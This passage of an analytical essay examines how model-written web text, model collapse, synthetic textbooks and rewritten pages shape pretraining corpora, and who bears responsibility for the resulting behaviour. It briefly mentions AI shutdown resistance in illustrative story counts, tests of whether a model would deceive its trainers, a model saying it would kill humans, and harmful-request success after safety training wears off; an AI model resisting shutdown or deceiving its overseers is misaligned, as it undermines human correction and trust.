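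Counts of punctuation and phrases don't depend on an AI-text detector. In pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as common per word as in 2023. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled in frequency but was still rare. A base model trained on a recent crawl would learn to use both at their new rates.

### From the crawl into a corpus

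All these figures describe the crawl, and filters remove most of a crawl before training. Nobody outside the companies that train commercial models has measured how much model-written text is left in their corpora, which models wrote it, or whether a finished model would express different opinions without it.

Filtering could raise or lower the share of model-written text. Language models helped train the Olmo 3 and FineWeb-Edu quality classifiers, so these may favour model-written pages. Deduplication removes little from a site that publishes a thousand differently worded articles on one subject. But a filter that favours academic writing will select more pages from university sites, which contain little model-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent of long pages are model-written, compared with only 15 per cent of short ones. Models may therefore have written a larger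 share of the tokens than of the pages, provided the detector works equally well on long and short texts.

If a developer filtered 1,000 English pages, 330 of them model-written, using a detector with Open Pangram's error rates, the filter would remove about 238 of the model-written pages and 30 of the 670 human-written ones. Nearly 13 per cent of the remaining pages would still be model-written. At the false-alarm rate found before 2022, the filter would also delete more than a quarter of the human-written pages that combine English with another language. Like the word lists and language detectors in earlier audits, it would remove the writing of some groups far more often than that of others.

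### How repeated training loses variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety or accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in *Nature* in 2024. Their work showed that even a simple bell curve degenerates if each new version is fitted only to samples from the last, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025).

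Suppose someone draws n numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them by calculating their mean and variance, draws n numbers from the new curve, and repeats the process. The variance measures how spread out the numbers are. On average,

new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

Variance is lost because the fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, and the numbers always lie at least as close to that mean, on average, as to the true one. With n = 100, each round keeps 99 per cent of the variance on average, so 100 rounds keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A few chains whose variance drifts upwards raise this average, and a typical chain keeps only about 13 per cent.

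Correcting the fit doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues analyse a version in which the true mean is known, so the expected variance never falls, and prove that the variance of almost every chain still shrinks towards zero. The same can happen to a quantity that is repeatedly multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. Its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave only 0.75 of it.

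The same drift affects opinions. Suppose a model learns from 100 shutdown stories, 70 of which end in resistance and 30 in compliance, and then writes 100 new ones for the next model. By chance, 74 of the new stories might end in resistance, and the next model would start from 74. Xie and Hu (2026) give the general result in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, which is that such a closed loop always ends with a single outcome. The probability that a given outcome is the one left equals its original share. This chain therefore has a 70 per cent chance of ending with only resistance and a 30 per cent chance of ending with only compliance, even though no step favours either view.

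In a corpus of trillions of tokens, the chance of losing a view through random sampling is negligible for common views, but not for rare ones. If one document in a million expresses a view, a sample of a million documents has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model that exactly matched a sample without the view would never express it.

Text generation can also cause a loss that larger samples don't prevent. Many systems have a temperature setting, which favours likely words when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If it did this to the two endings of the shutdown story, the share with resistance would rise from 70 per cent to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent. A model trained only on those stories and sampled in the same way would write resistance 97 per cent of the time. Xie and Hu list low temperature among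 the causes of collapse for this reason.

Experiments with image models suggest that variance isn't always the best warning sign. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, note that variance usually takes very many rounds to vanish, so its loss is rarely a practical concern. Starting from 32,768 real images, they trained a chain of image generators, each on the previous one's output. The first generators produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training data. The images had bunched into tight clusters, though their overall range had changed little. By analogy, a language model could still cover every subject but with less variety in each, though this experiment didn't involve text.

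### When keeping the old text is enough

Model-written text adds to the existing web rather than replacing it, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when each model trains on the original data plus everything generated since. They found in 2024 that the error stays bounded in a simple statistical model.

Estimating the mean of a bell curve shows why. Let σ² be the curve's variance, and let each round add n new numbers. If every round replaces the old data, the errors add up, and after T rounds the expected squared error in the mean is

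T × σ²/n

If the data accumulate, the numbers added in round t make up only 1/t of the total, so they shift the estimate by only 1/t as much. The expected squared error becomes

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) × σ²/n

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the original error by 100, while accumulating data multiplies it by less than 1.64.

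Xu and colleagues show that a developer can also prevent collapse without keeping any old data, by generating more new data each round. If the amount doubles every round, the total error never exceeds twice the original error. In general, the amount has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and faster still if the fitting method is biased.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a broader result for accumulating data. Under certain conditions, a model stays close to the truth even as the share of real data falls towards zero, and the amount of data per round has to grow only very slowly with the number of rounds. The main condition is that small changes to the model's parameters change its predictions smoothly. They think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately.

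They also constructed cases where accumulation fails. In one, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though all the real data are still in the training set. Keeping the human-written web in the training data therefore does not by itself guarantee that later models will be accurate.

These guarantees also assume that the new text is a fair sample of what the model learned, which chatbot output isn't. In the example with a temperature of 0.5, suppose each generation adds as many stories as the original corpus held and nobody deletes any. The share ending in resistance rises from 70 to 77 and then 82 per cent. This is slower than the rise to 84 and 97 per cent, but it continues unless people keep adding their own stories. Post-training distorts the sample further, since assistants don't reproduce the range of views in the corpus even at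 normal temperature.

### Models that learn from one another

The web contains the output of many models, so a new model rarely learns only from its own predecessor. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) studied this situation with three copies of OPT-350m, a small Meta model. One copy was fine-tuned on school mathematics and the other two on different sets of science questions. Each copy then trained for 15 rounds on a mixture that could include its own private data, ordinary books and text written by all three copies.

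When half the mixture was model-written, the copies learned about one another's specialities. One copy's loss on answers in another's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the specialist's. The copies gained knowledge that their own data lacked, but also became more alike. Vu and colleagues suggest that models could converge on particular viewpoints in the same way, although they measured only how well the models answered questions.

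This convergence could add to the uniformity already visible in base models, but testing this would require two corpora that differ only in whether they include model-written pages.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A disposition can also pass between models through text that doesn't express it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the experiment that Xie and Hu describe, researchers gave a copy of a model a liking for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on that data, and it came to like owls too. Filtering the data to enforce a strict format did not prevent this. The effect also occurred when the data was code or written reasoning.

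The effect did not occur when the two models came from different starting models. A toy network shows why a shared starting model might matter. Suppose its answer to a number puzzle is a + b and its liking for owls is b, with both parameters starting at 0. The teacher has a = 0 and b = 1, so it answers 1. A student that starts from the same network and learns to answer 1 will adjust a and b equally and end with both at 0.5, which gives it half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's network solved the puzzle with parameters other than b, the same training would leave its liking for owls at 0.

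This condition makes subliminal learning unlikely to pass traits from the crawl to a new model. A model pretrained from scratch doesn't start from the parameters of the models that wrote the pages, and those pages come from many different models. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write post-training data for another version built on the same base. Xie and Hu add that researchers don't yet know whether such traits survive several rounds of training.

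Text that openly shows how an AI behaves can influence a later model even if the AI and the later model weren't trained from related starting models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, describes an example. Early versions of the model sometimes mentioned details of invented scenarios, including a fictional food company, that researchers had used to test whether an earlier Claude model would deceive its trainers. Anthropic traced the details to published transcripts of those tests, which were in the pretraining data. An invented company name makes such a source easy to recognise, but there would be no similar clue if a model picked up a more cheerful tone or a political lean from millions of pages.

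## Synthetic textbooks and rewritten web pages

Some developers have replaced part of the scraped text in their pretraining corpora with textbooks and exercises written by a model, or with web pages that a model has rewritten in another style. Since people write the instructions for this text, a corpus made this way might be closer to an authored specification.

### Textbooks for a coding model

Microsoft's phi models made the idea well known. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues introduced the first, phi-1, in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They started with 35 billion tokens of Python code from public repositories and a programming forum, but thought much of it would teach a beginner very little. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 files for their educational value to a student learning basic coding, then trained a small classifier to predict its ratings for the rest, much as FineWeb-Edu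 later did for web pages. This filtering left about 6 billion tokens.

GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model asked for a textbook over and over tends to repeat the same concepts with minor changes, so the researchers used the prompts to force variety. Each textbook prompt restricted the topic and intended reader, and each exercise prompt restricted the function name. They took the idea from TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by a model, where each prompt listed random words that the story had to include.

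phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and made about eight passes over its 7 billion tokens before training on the exercises. It solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. StarCoder, a model 12 times larger that had trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6 per cent, or 40.8 with a special prompt.

The textbooks contributed little of this. In a smaller version of the model, filtering the code raised the score from 12 to 18 per cent, adding the textbooks raised it to 20, and training on the exercises raised it to 45. The exercises have the same format as the test, so Gunasekar and colleagues removed the 40 per cent that most resembled the test problems and retrained the full-sized model. It still scored 45.1 per cent. Close matches with the test therefore don't explain most of the result.

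The uniform training text made phi-1 sensitive to small changes in a prompt. It did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes. In one case it could write a three-layer network but failed at four layers until the researchers added a line of code at the start of the prompt.

### From coding to general knowledge

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, applied the method to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics, put samples of web text in the prompts for variety, and generated about 20 billion tokens. The only human-written text in the corpus for their model, phi-1.5, was 6 billion tokens of code. They also trained a model of the same size only on filtered web pages and code. On a set of hard science questions, phi-1.5 scored 44.4 per cent and the other model scored 32.9, but the two scored about the same on HellaSwag, a test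 of everyday situations.

The researchers also wrote 86 prompts designed to draw out offensive text and graded the answers by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34, Falcon-7B on 50 and Llama 2 7B on 54. Falcon and Llama are over five times larger than phi-1.5 and differ from it in more than their data, so the web-only model would have been a better comparison. phi-1.5 was trained on almost no human prose from the web, yet it failed about two prompts in five. Some of its offensive associations may have come from the model that generated its textbooks.

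Li and colleagues asked several language models what an AI would do first on becoming self-aware. Falcon answered that it would try to kill the humans. phi-1.5 answered that it would try to understand the motives behind their instructions, then explained theory of mind, the ability to recognise that others have their own beliefs. The researchers take this as a sign that web-trained models fall back on science fiction and theirs on textbooks. But Llama 2, also trained on web text, answered only that it would try to find out what it was made of. The experiments on text about AI are much better evidence than this single prompt, which is only an illustration.

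By the fourth generation of its Phi models, Microsoft had added more web text back to the training data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

| Source | Share of phi-4's training | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.2 |
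| Code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 1.7 |

phi-4 was trained on each synthetic passage more than 11 times as often as on each web page. The synthetic text came in 50 broad types, most of them built around a "seed", such as an extract from a web page or a question from a forum. phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, which the researchers call its teacher, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, so a student model can surpass its teacher in some areas. The phi-4 report's safety scores show little about the corpus, because the team measured them after safety post-training.

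Microsoft did not release all the details of how it made this text, but Cosmopedia is an open attempt at something similar. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI, it contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, which the open model Mixtral generated from web-derived prompts on a fixed set of topics. DatologyAI trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on 14 benchmarks. Training on 60 per cent web text and 40 per cent Cosmopedia gave an average score of 55.8, against 53.5 for web text alone. DatologyAI also found that plain summaries of existing web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia. Much of the benefit may therefore come from packing facts more densely, which doesn't require new content.

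### Rewriting pages in another style

Rewriting a page takes less compute than writing one from scratch, because the page supplies the facts and a small model can rephrase them. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite pages from C4 in four styles: simple sentences for a toddler, English like Wikipedia's, obscure language for scholars, and questions with answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. They then trained models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

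A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with question-and-answer rewrites of web pages averaged 49.4 per cent on eight general tests, against 47.4 per cent for a model trained for as long on the same pages in their original form. The researchers estimate that rewriting made pretraining about three times faster.

Abdin and colleagues explain that style might matter so much because a model that sees a fact only in forum posts learns that the fact is unlikely to come up in a chat, which reads very differently. Rewriting the fact in a chatbot's style makes it easier for the model to use in conversation. By the same reasoning, any opinion or assumption in a rewritten page could influence an assistant more than it would have in the original.

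In an invented example, a forum user writes: "Not a mechanic, but I think that squeal is the belt. Mine did it last winter and the dealer wanted $400, what a joke. Spray water on it. If the noise stops, it's the belt." A developer prompts a model to rewrite the post as a short lesson, and the model writes: "A squealing engine indicates a worn drive belt. To confirm this, spray water on the belt. If the noise stops, replace the belt, which normally lasts 60,000 miles."

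| | Forum post | Lesson | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Chatty, first person | Impersonal instructions | The developer, by asking for a lesson |
| Hedging | "Not a mechanic, but I think" | "Indicates" | The rewriting model, since the prompt didn't mention certainty |
| Viewpoint | A car owner annoyed with dealers | No visible speaker | Both: a lesson has no narrator, but the model chose to drop the complaint about price |
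| Errors | Perhaps a wrong diagnosis | The same diagnosis, plus a mileage that nobody gave | The user for the first, the rewriting model for the second |

Real rewrites show similar changes. Maini and colleagues print an informal first-person post about turkey burgers that breaks off as the spices go into the meat. The Wikipedia-style version drops the first person and adds cooking times of five minutes a side in the pan, then two or three under the grill. Another page breaks off while naming the source of a car's 8.4 rating, and the rewrite fills in "The Car Connection." In the question-and-answer version of that page, the answer to a question about the car's problems begins "We have 4,850,420."

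The researchers scored 1,000 pairs of original and rewritten texts for similarity in meaning and concluded that the rewrites added no information. But an overall similarity score would barely change if a rewrite invented a cooking time. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their largest gain, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model trained only on rewritten text scored 44.0 per cent, against 34.1 for the one trained on the originals. The researchers suggest that the rewriting model had corrected misconceptions. If so, the corpus now reflects what that model treats as a misconception, although the prompt asked only for a change of format.

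### Rewriting at the scale of the web

Nvidia applied the method to about eleven years of Common Crawl. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote pages that scored low for quality in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and mistakes. It turned high-scoring pages into questions with answers, condensed passages, lists of facts and other versions, so that later models could train on the same knowledge without repeating the same text.

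A quality filter that deletes a low-scoring page removes both its information and its author's style, while rewriting the page may keep the information and replace the style. The rewrite can also be much shorter. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web pages averaged 1,243 tokens and their Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708, though a limit of 1,024 tokens per rewrite accounts for some of the difference.

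Su and colleagues trained pairs of 8-billion-parameter models to measure the effect of rewriting low-scoring web pages. Rewriting raised the average on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 48.2 to 47.1. The researchers say such drops may come from misinformation added in the rewriting, but they did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals.

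DatologyAI reports larger gains for its own method, *BeyondWeb*, which uses more varied rewriting instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 per cent *BeyondWeb* text averaged 63.7 on the company's 14 tests. The average was 61.1 when Nvidia's high-quality synthetic text replaced the *BeyondWeb* text, and 56.6 with lightly filtered web text alone. But DatologyAI sells data curation. It also started from better pages than those in the web-only corpus, so rewriting may not explain the whole gain.

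The report says that rewriting became the dominant approach to synthetic pretraining data in 2025, and that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 all described substantial use of it or gains from it. Outsiders can't tell how much the flagship models of 2026 depend on it, because few developers disclose enough.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Most of this work aims to improve test scores. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead rewrote text to change how a model behaves. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A Llama model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as material for schoolchildren, such as a podcast, a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and child, producing more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those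 dialogues into short moral lessons.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the corpus and gave them all nearly the same post-training, including examples of refusals. After this, the models seldom complied with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
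|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The full method also inserted a special marker throughout harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker in dangerous contexts. As the model writes, a program can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker. The full method reduced the success rate to about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when the model learned the marker only during fine-tuning.

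Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse, a result similar to the experiments in which some 4chan text made a model easier to correct. The refusal dialogues and moral lessons together lowered the figure from 33.6 to 20.0 per cent, and adding them in effect moves part of post-training into pretraining. The result supports the idea that a corpus can determine what remains when safety training wears off. How easily it wears off varies, and the models in *Alignment Pretraining* generally kept their post-training behaviour after unrelated fine-tuning.

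### How much synthetic text to use

Few developers have found it best to drop natural text altogether. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with their previous model, which was also trained on web pages. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on mathematics, but 14.8 lower on trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half the corpus, the trivia loss shrank to 7.7 points. Models trained only on synthetic text also hallucinated more facts.

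The studies differ in how much synthetic text they used and why.

| Study | Synthetic share | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|
| *Rephrasing the Web* | 50% | Chose it so the model would still learn to handle messy text |
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | 55%, plus some synthetic code | Compared several mixtures, then favoured factual knowledge |
| *BeyondWeb* | 40% | Fixed it for all comparisons |

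*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports a more systematic search. The best share of rewritten text was about 30 per cent, while the best share of textbook-style text was often less than 5 per cent at small scale. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the textbooks from random Common Crawl keywords, so a stronger model or carefully chosen topics might justify a larger share.

phi-4's mixture wasn't simply the one with the highest score. Two mixtures with more synthetic text did slightly better on average, but the team wanted a model that knew more facts. It still has gaps, and sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible name. Models trained only on rewritten pages have a different weakness. Maini and colleagues found them clearly worse at predicting text from Hacker News, philosophy papers and old books, whose symbols and styles the rewriter had smoothed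 away.

These comparisons measure skill and prediction, but none tests whether replacing 30 or 50 per cent of a corpus with one model's prose changes the opinions in the output of the model trained on it.

### Who writes commissioned text

The claim that synthetic text makes a corpus authored is strongest for the instructions, which people can read, dispute and revise. The scoring rules in *Safety Pretraining* give 2 points to a text that briefly mentions political or religious beliefs, and 4 to one that calls for overthrowing a corrupt government. A reader who thinks this treats ordinary politics as a hazard can point to the specific rule, as they could to a clause in OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers can also trace some faults to their own choices. Abdin and colleagues attribute phi-4's trouble with strict formatting partly to generating mostly questions and reasoning tasks, and expect more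 targeted text to fix it.

But an instruction settles only part of what the model writes. Suppose a developer has the 100 shutdown stories rewritten in clearer English, and the rewriting model, itself an assistant, changes the ending of one resisting story in five. Resistance falls from 70 stories to 56. If m is the rewritten share of the corpus, then

probability of resistance = m × 0.56 + (1 − m) × 0.70

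With equal amounts of each, the fitted model resists 63 per cent of the time. Nobody chose that rate; the developer had asked only for clearer English.

Rewritten pages pick up habits that the rewriting model learned from its own corpus and post-training. In one example from *Safety Pretraining*, the model was instructed to turn a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and child, and to keep the original ideas. The parent says that "some people in our country" did hurtful things, so the speaker is now an American. The printed excerpt leaves out the town, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

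DatologyAI found that the choice of rewriting model made little difference to test scores, and that models with more than 3 billion parameters brought only small further gains. A developer could therefore reasonably choose a rewriter on cost alone, without checking what views its output expresses.

Reading the output would reveal such changes, but there is far too much of it. Nvidia's synthetic text would take more than 10,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Developers instead check samples and adjust the prompt. Maini and colleagues revised their prompt many times because early versions produced text that skipped important details. They also showed GPT-4o the prompts and results and asked it for improvements, so a model helped write the instructions as well as the text.

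## Who wrote the specification: no one, everyone or the curators

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus was not commissioned by anyone. Calling the corpus an unauthored specification suggests that nobody is responsible for the behaviour it produces, but whether that is right depends on what counts as an author.

### What the author of a specification does

A specification's author normally intends the behaviour, knows what the text contains, can revise it, and answers for the result. OpenAI meets all four conditions for its Model Spec. A corpus is closer to a poetry anthology, whose editor publishes other people's writing.

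| Mark of authorship | OpenAI's Model Spec | A poetry anthology |
|---|---|---|
| Intending the effect | The writers state the behaviour they want | The editor has a purpose for the book, though each poet had another |
| Knowing the content | Anyone can read it through | The editor has read every poem |
| Power to revise | OpenAI changes it after criticism | The editor can add, drop or reorder poems but not rewrite them |
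| Answering for the result | OpenAI publishes it and explains why models depart from it | The editor signs the preface and takes the reviews |

The marks of authorship can belong to different people. A minister answers for a bill that civil servants drafted, and a ghostwriter knows every line of a memoir that someone else will defend in interviews.

The philosopher Foucault argued in *What is an Author?* (1969) that writing a text doesn't by itself make someone its author. In his view, a private letter has a signer and an anonymous poster has a writer, but neither has an author. He used "author-function" for the role an author's name plays in grouping texts and guiding how readers treat them. The kinds of text that societies give an author change over time. Medieval readers accepted stories and epics without asking who wrote them, but believed a medical treatise only if it carried a name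 like Hippocrates. By the eighteenth century, readers required an author's name for literature but no longer for science.

Foucault argues that books came to have real authors when writers could be punished for what they wrote, and that rules about ownership came later. If he is right, a corpus can have millions of writers but no author, and naming an author is partly a decision about whom to hold responsible.

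Foucault also lists four tests that Saint Jerome used to decide whether several texts had the same author: even quality, consistent doctrine, uniform style, and no mention of events after the author's death. A raw crawl fails all four. A filtered corpus comes a little closer to passing on quality and style, because a classifier has removed the pages least like the examples it was trained on. A corpus that a single model has rewritten comes closer still.

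### No one

The people who wrote the pages were writing for other readers, not for a model. Nobody has read a whole corpus, and reading Olmo 3's would take tens of thousands of years. Writers also could not have foreseen how their pages would affect a model, because the effect depends on the other pages and on later training. For example, the people who posted abuse on 4chan almost certainly did not intend to make a model easier to correct.

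Matthias's 2004 article on learning machines, *The responsibility gap*, gives a reason to think that nobody is responsible for a trained model's behaviour either. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of actions nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, and calls this the responsibility gap.

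One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted itself to the building since it was installed. Matthias adds that nobody can look up what a neural network has stored or what it lacks, and that people can only test how it behaves.

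The lift is an imperfect analogy for a corpus because it went on learning after the sale, from passengers the manufacturer never saw. A developer pretrains a language model before release, on text it selected and can keep, and can test the finished model for as long as it likes before selling it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Being unable to predict a particular reply doesn't excuse a developer for releasing a model untested.

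The answer "no one" also leaves out writers who had a purpose, such as the officials who script China's news and the developers who commission textbooks. It is most accurate as a claim about the whole corpus, which nobody composed with the model's eventual behaviour in mind.

### Everyone

The author might instead be collective. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that a large model, like print and internet search, lets people use information that other people have accumulated. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four researchers, defines a cultural technology in a 2025 blog post as one that changes how ideas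 pass from mind to mind, as writing and sound recording did.

Farrell and colleagues compare a model with a market price, which condenses what many buyers and sellers know and want but leaves out most of the detail. The comparison explains how a corpus can determine behaviour without anyone planning it. But it doesn't make everyone an author, just as no one expects shoppers to justify the price of bread because each of them affects it slightly.

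The price comparison also suggests that particular people might be responsible for correcting a process to which everyone contributes. Prices omit harms such as carbon emissions unless a government corrects the prices, for instance with a tax. Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier technologies acquired editors, libel laws and deposit insurance only because people worked to create them.

They also deny that large models are agents. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, calls it a category error to think of them as self-motivated agents in the making. That is hard to maintain now that models carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. But the claim about where a model's habits come from doesn't depend on this denial, since an agent can also learn habits from a culture.

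Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thinks the people who supply a model's data should get credit and sometimes money, an idea called data dignity. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarises a talk in which Lanier treats a model as a collaboration among these people and proposes explaining each output by how much particular inputs influenced it, relative to others. Walters (2025), in *Jaron Lanier's "Oy, AI"*, quotes Lanier's comparison of the Talmud, where readers can see the contributors disagreeing, with Wikipedia, which mostly hides them behind a single voice. Lanier would like AI to be more like the Talmud. In TechCentral.ie's *Jaron Lanier*, he is amused that chatbots now write fluent defences of data dignity because they trained on so much text about it.

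Credit of this kind suits some outputs better than others. If a program paints in the manner of a living artist, that artist's pictures are an obvious source, but a political lean may draw on so many pages that it has no main contributor. If a company divided $1 billion equally among the 3.15 billion documents behind Olmo 3's training mix, the payment would be about 32 cents per document. Lanier instead wants to trace the most influential contributors to an output, according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting-industry site. That would not necessarily cover the billions of people who contributed only to the background.

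Some contributors also supply far more than others. Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. It draws on about 311,000 sites, and 1 per cent of them supplied 75 per cent of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* together supplied 3 per cent.

Even the largest contributors can't revise what a finished model has already learned from their text. The BBC can block crawlers, but that only keeps its articles out of later corpora.

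### The curators

Curators can change the sources, filters and mixture before training the next model. They select and arrange other people's writing, as an anthology's editor does, so it seems natural to call them the corpus's authors.

*Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) sets out a programme for studying the people who make datasets. It describes datasets as infrastructure, which users stop noticing as long as it works. Building a dataset takes many subjective decisions, but other researchers who come to rely on it tend to forget those decisions and treat the dataset as neutral. They then come to see better scores on a popular dataset as progress in the field. The paper compares such datasets to laboratory fruit flies, which are cheap and easy to handle but can draw attention away from more complicated processes.

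They propose recovering the decisions by reading a dataset and its documentation as a text, interviewing the people who built it, tracing how other researchers came to treat it as an authority, and observing laboratories at work. They began with computer vision, where people often label pictures by hand and so have at least looked at them, whereas nobody looks at most of a web corpus. Their account still fits the history of quality filters well. Gururangan and colleagues note that the GPT-3 paper called Wikipedia high-quality text without explaining why, and later developers kept using it as an example of good text.

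Curators, however, fall short of authorship in both intention and knowledge. They usually choose a mixture for its test scores, not for the conduct it produces. They also differ from most editors, because they select documents by formula and read only a sample of them.

Curators might not have foreseen a model's dispositions even if they had tried, since training on stories about badly behaved AIs can make a model behave better. Researchers have begun to study how well such effects can be predicted. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), an auditor receives examples from a post-training dataset and predicts whether training on them would change a model's behaviour in a surprising way. A judge compares the prediction with the hidden behaviour and gives partial credit if the auditor identifies the right mechanism but the wrong subject. *From Data to Behavior*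 (2026) also deals with predicting unintended behaviour before training, using data designed to instil a fondness for pandas or Ronald Reagan. These studies concern fine-tuning datasets, which are much smaller than pretraining corpora, but work like this could help establish what a careful curator should have expected.

### Many hands

"The curators" are many people at different organisations. An engineer at Common Crawl chose the formula that ranks sites, and a model from another company may have rated the pages. Someone set the cut-off for keeping them, a different team ran post-training, and an executive approved the release.

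The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, he argued, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extended the argument to oil spills, bank failures and the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thompson asks whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person could have done otherwise, without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion.

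Causing a model's behaviour is different from being responsible for it. A novelist who wrote about a murderous computer in 1968 may have contributed to a model's resistance to being switched off, but could not have known this. A curator who included the novel in the training corpus could still be responsible for its effect, despite having written none of it.

A curator might reply that every developer uses Common Crawl, so the model would have turned out much the same whoever built it. Thompson rejects this excuse because it would clear everyone else too, leaving nobody responsible.

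Ignorance is a better excuse, but he accepts it only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, an official needs to have foreseen only that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the particular mistake. Nobody at Google could have known which pages about same-sex marriage C4's word list would delete, but a rule that deletes a whole page for a single word was always likely to remove some harmless ones.

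Thompson admits that even after everyone has answered for their own mistakes, the harm may be greater than those mistakes added together. He argues that declaring everyone responsible doesn't solve this, because then no one is likely to act. He proposes that organisations name particular people in advance to monitor how decisions are made and correct the process. These people need enough independence to criticise the process and enough inside knowledge to understand it, and the two can conflict. A developer could apply this by making a named group accountable for how each new data mixture affects a model's conduct as well as its test scores.

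*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) responds to the idea of a responsibility gap by arguing that too many people are responsible for what AI does, not too few. On Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to an explanation, and sometimes the driver owes them only that and an apology. Kiener concedes that his argument isn't conclusive and that most philosophers don't recognise this form of responsibility.

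His rule makes most candidates for authorship fairly easy to classify. Bloggers and novelists have no duty to guard against what a future model does with their sentences. A company that sells an assistant has a duty to guard against harm to its users, and its choice of corpus helps cause the assistant's behaviour. It would therefore have to answer for that behaviour even if its staff were careful and did not expect it. Common Crawl is harder to place, because it supplies raw material for many purposes and deliberately leaves most filtering to others.

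### Whether better tracing tools increase the duty

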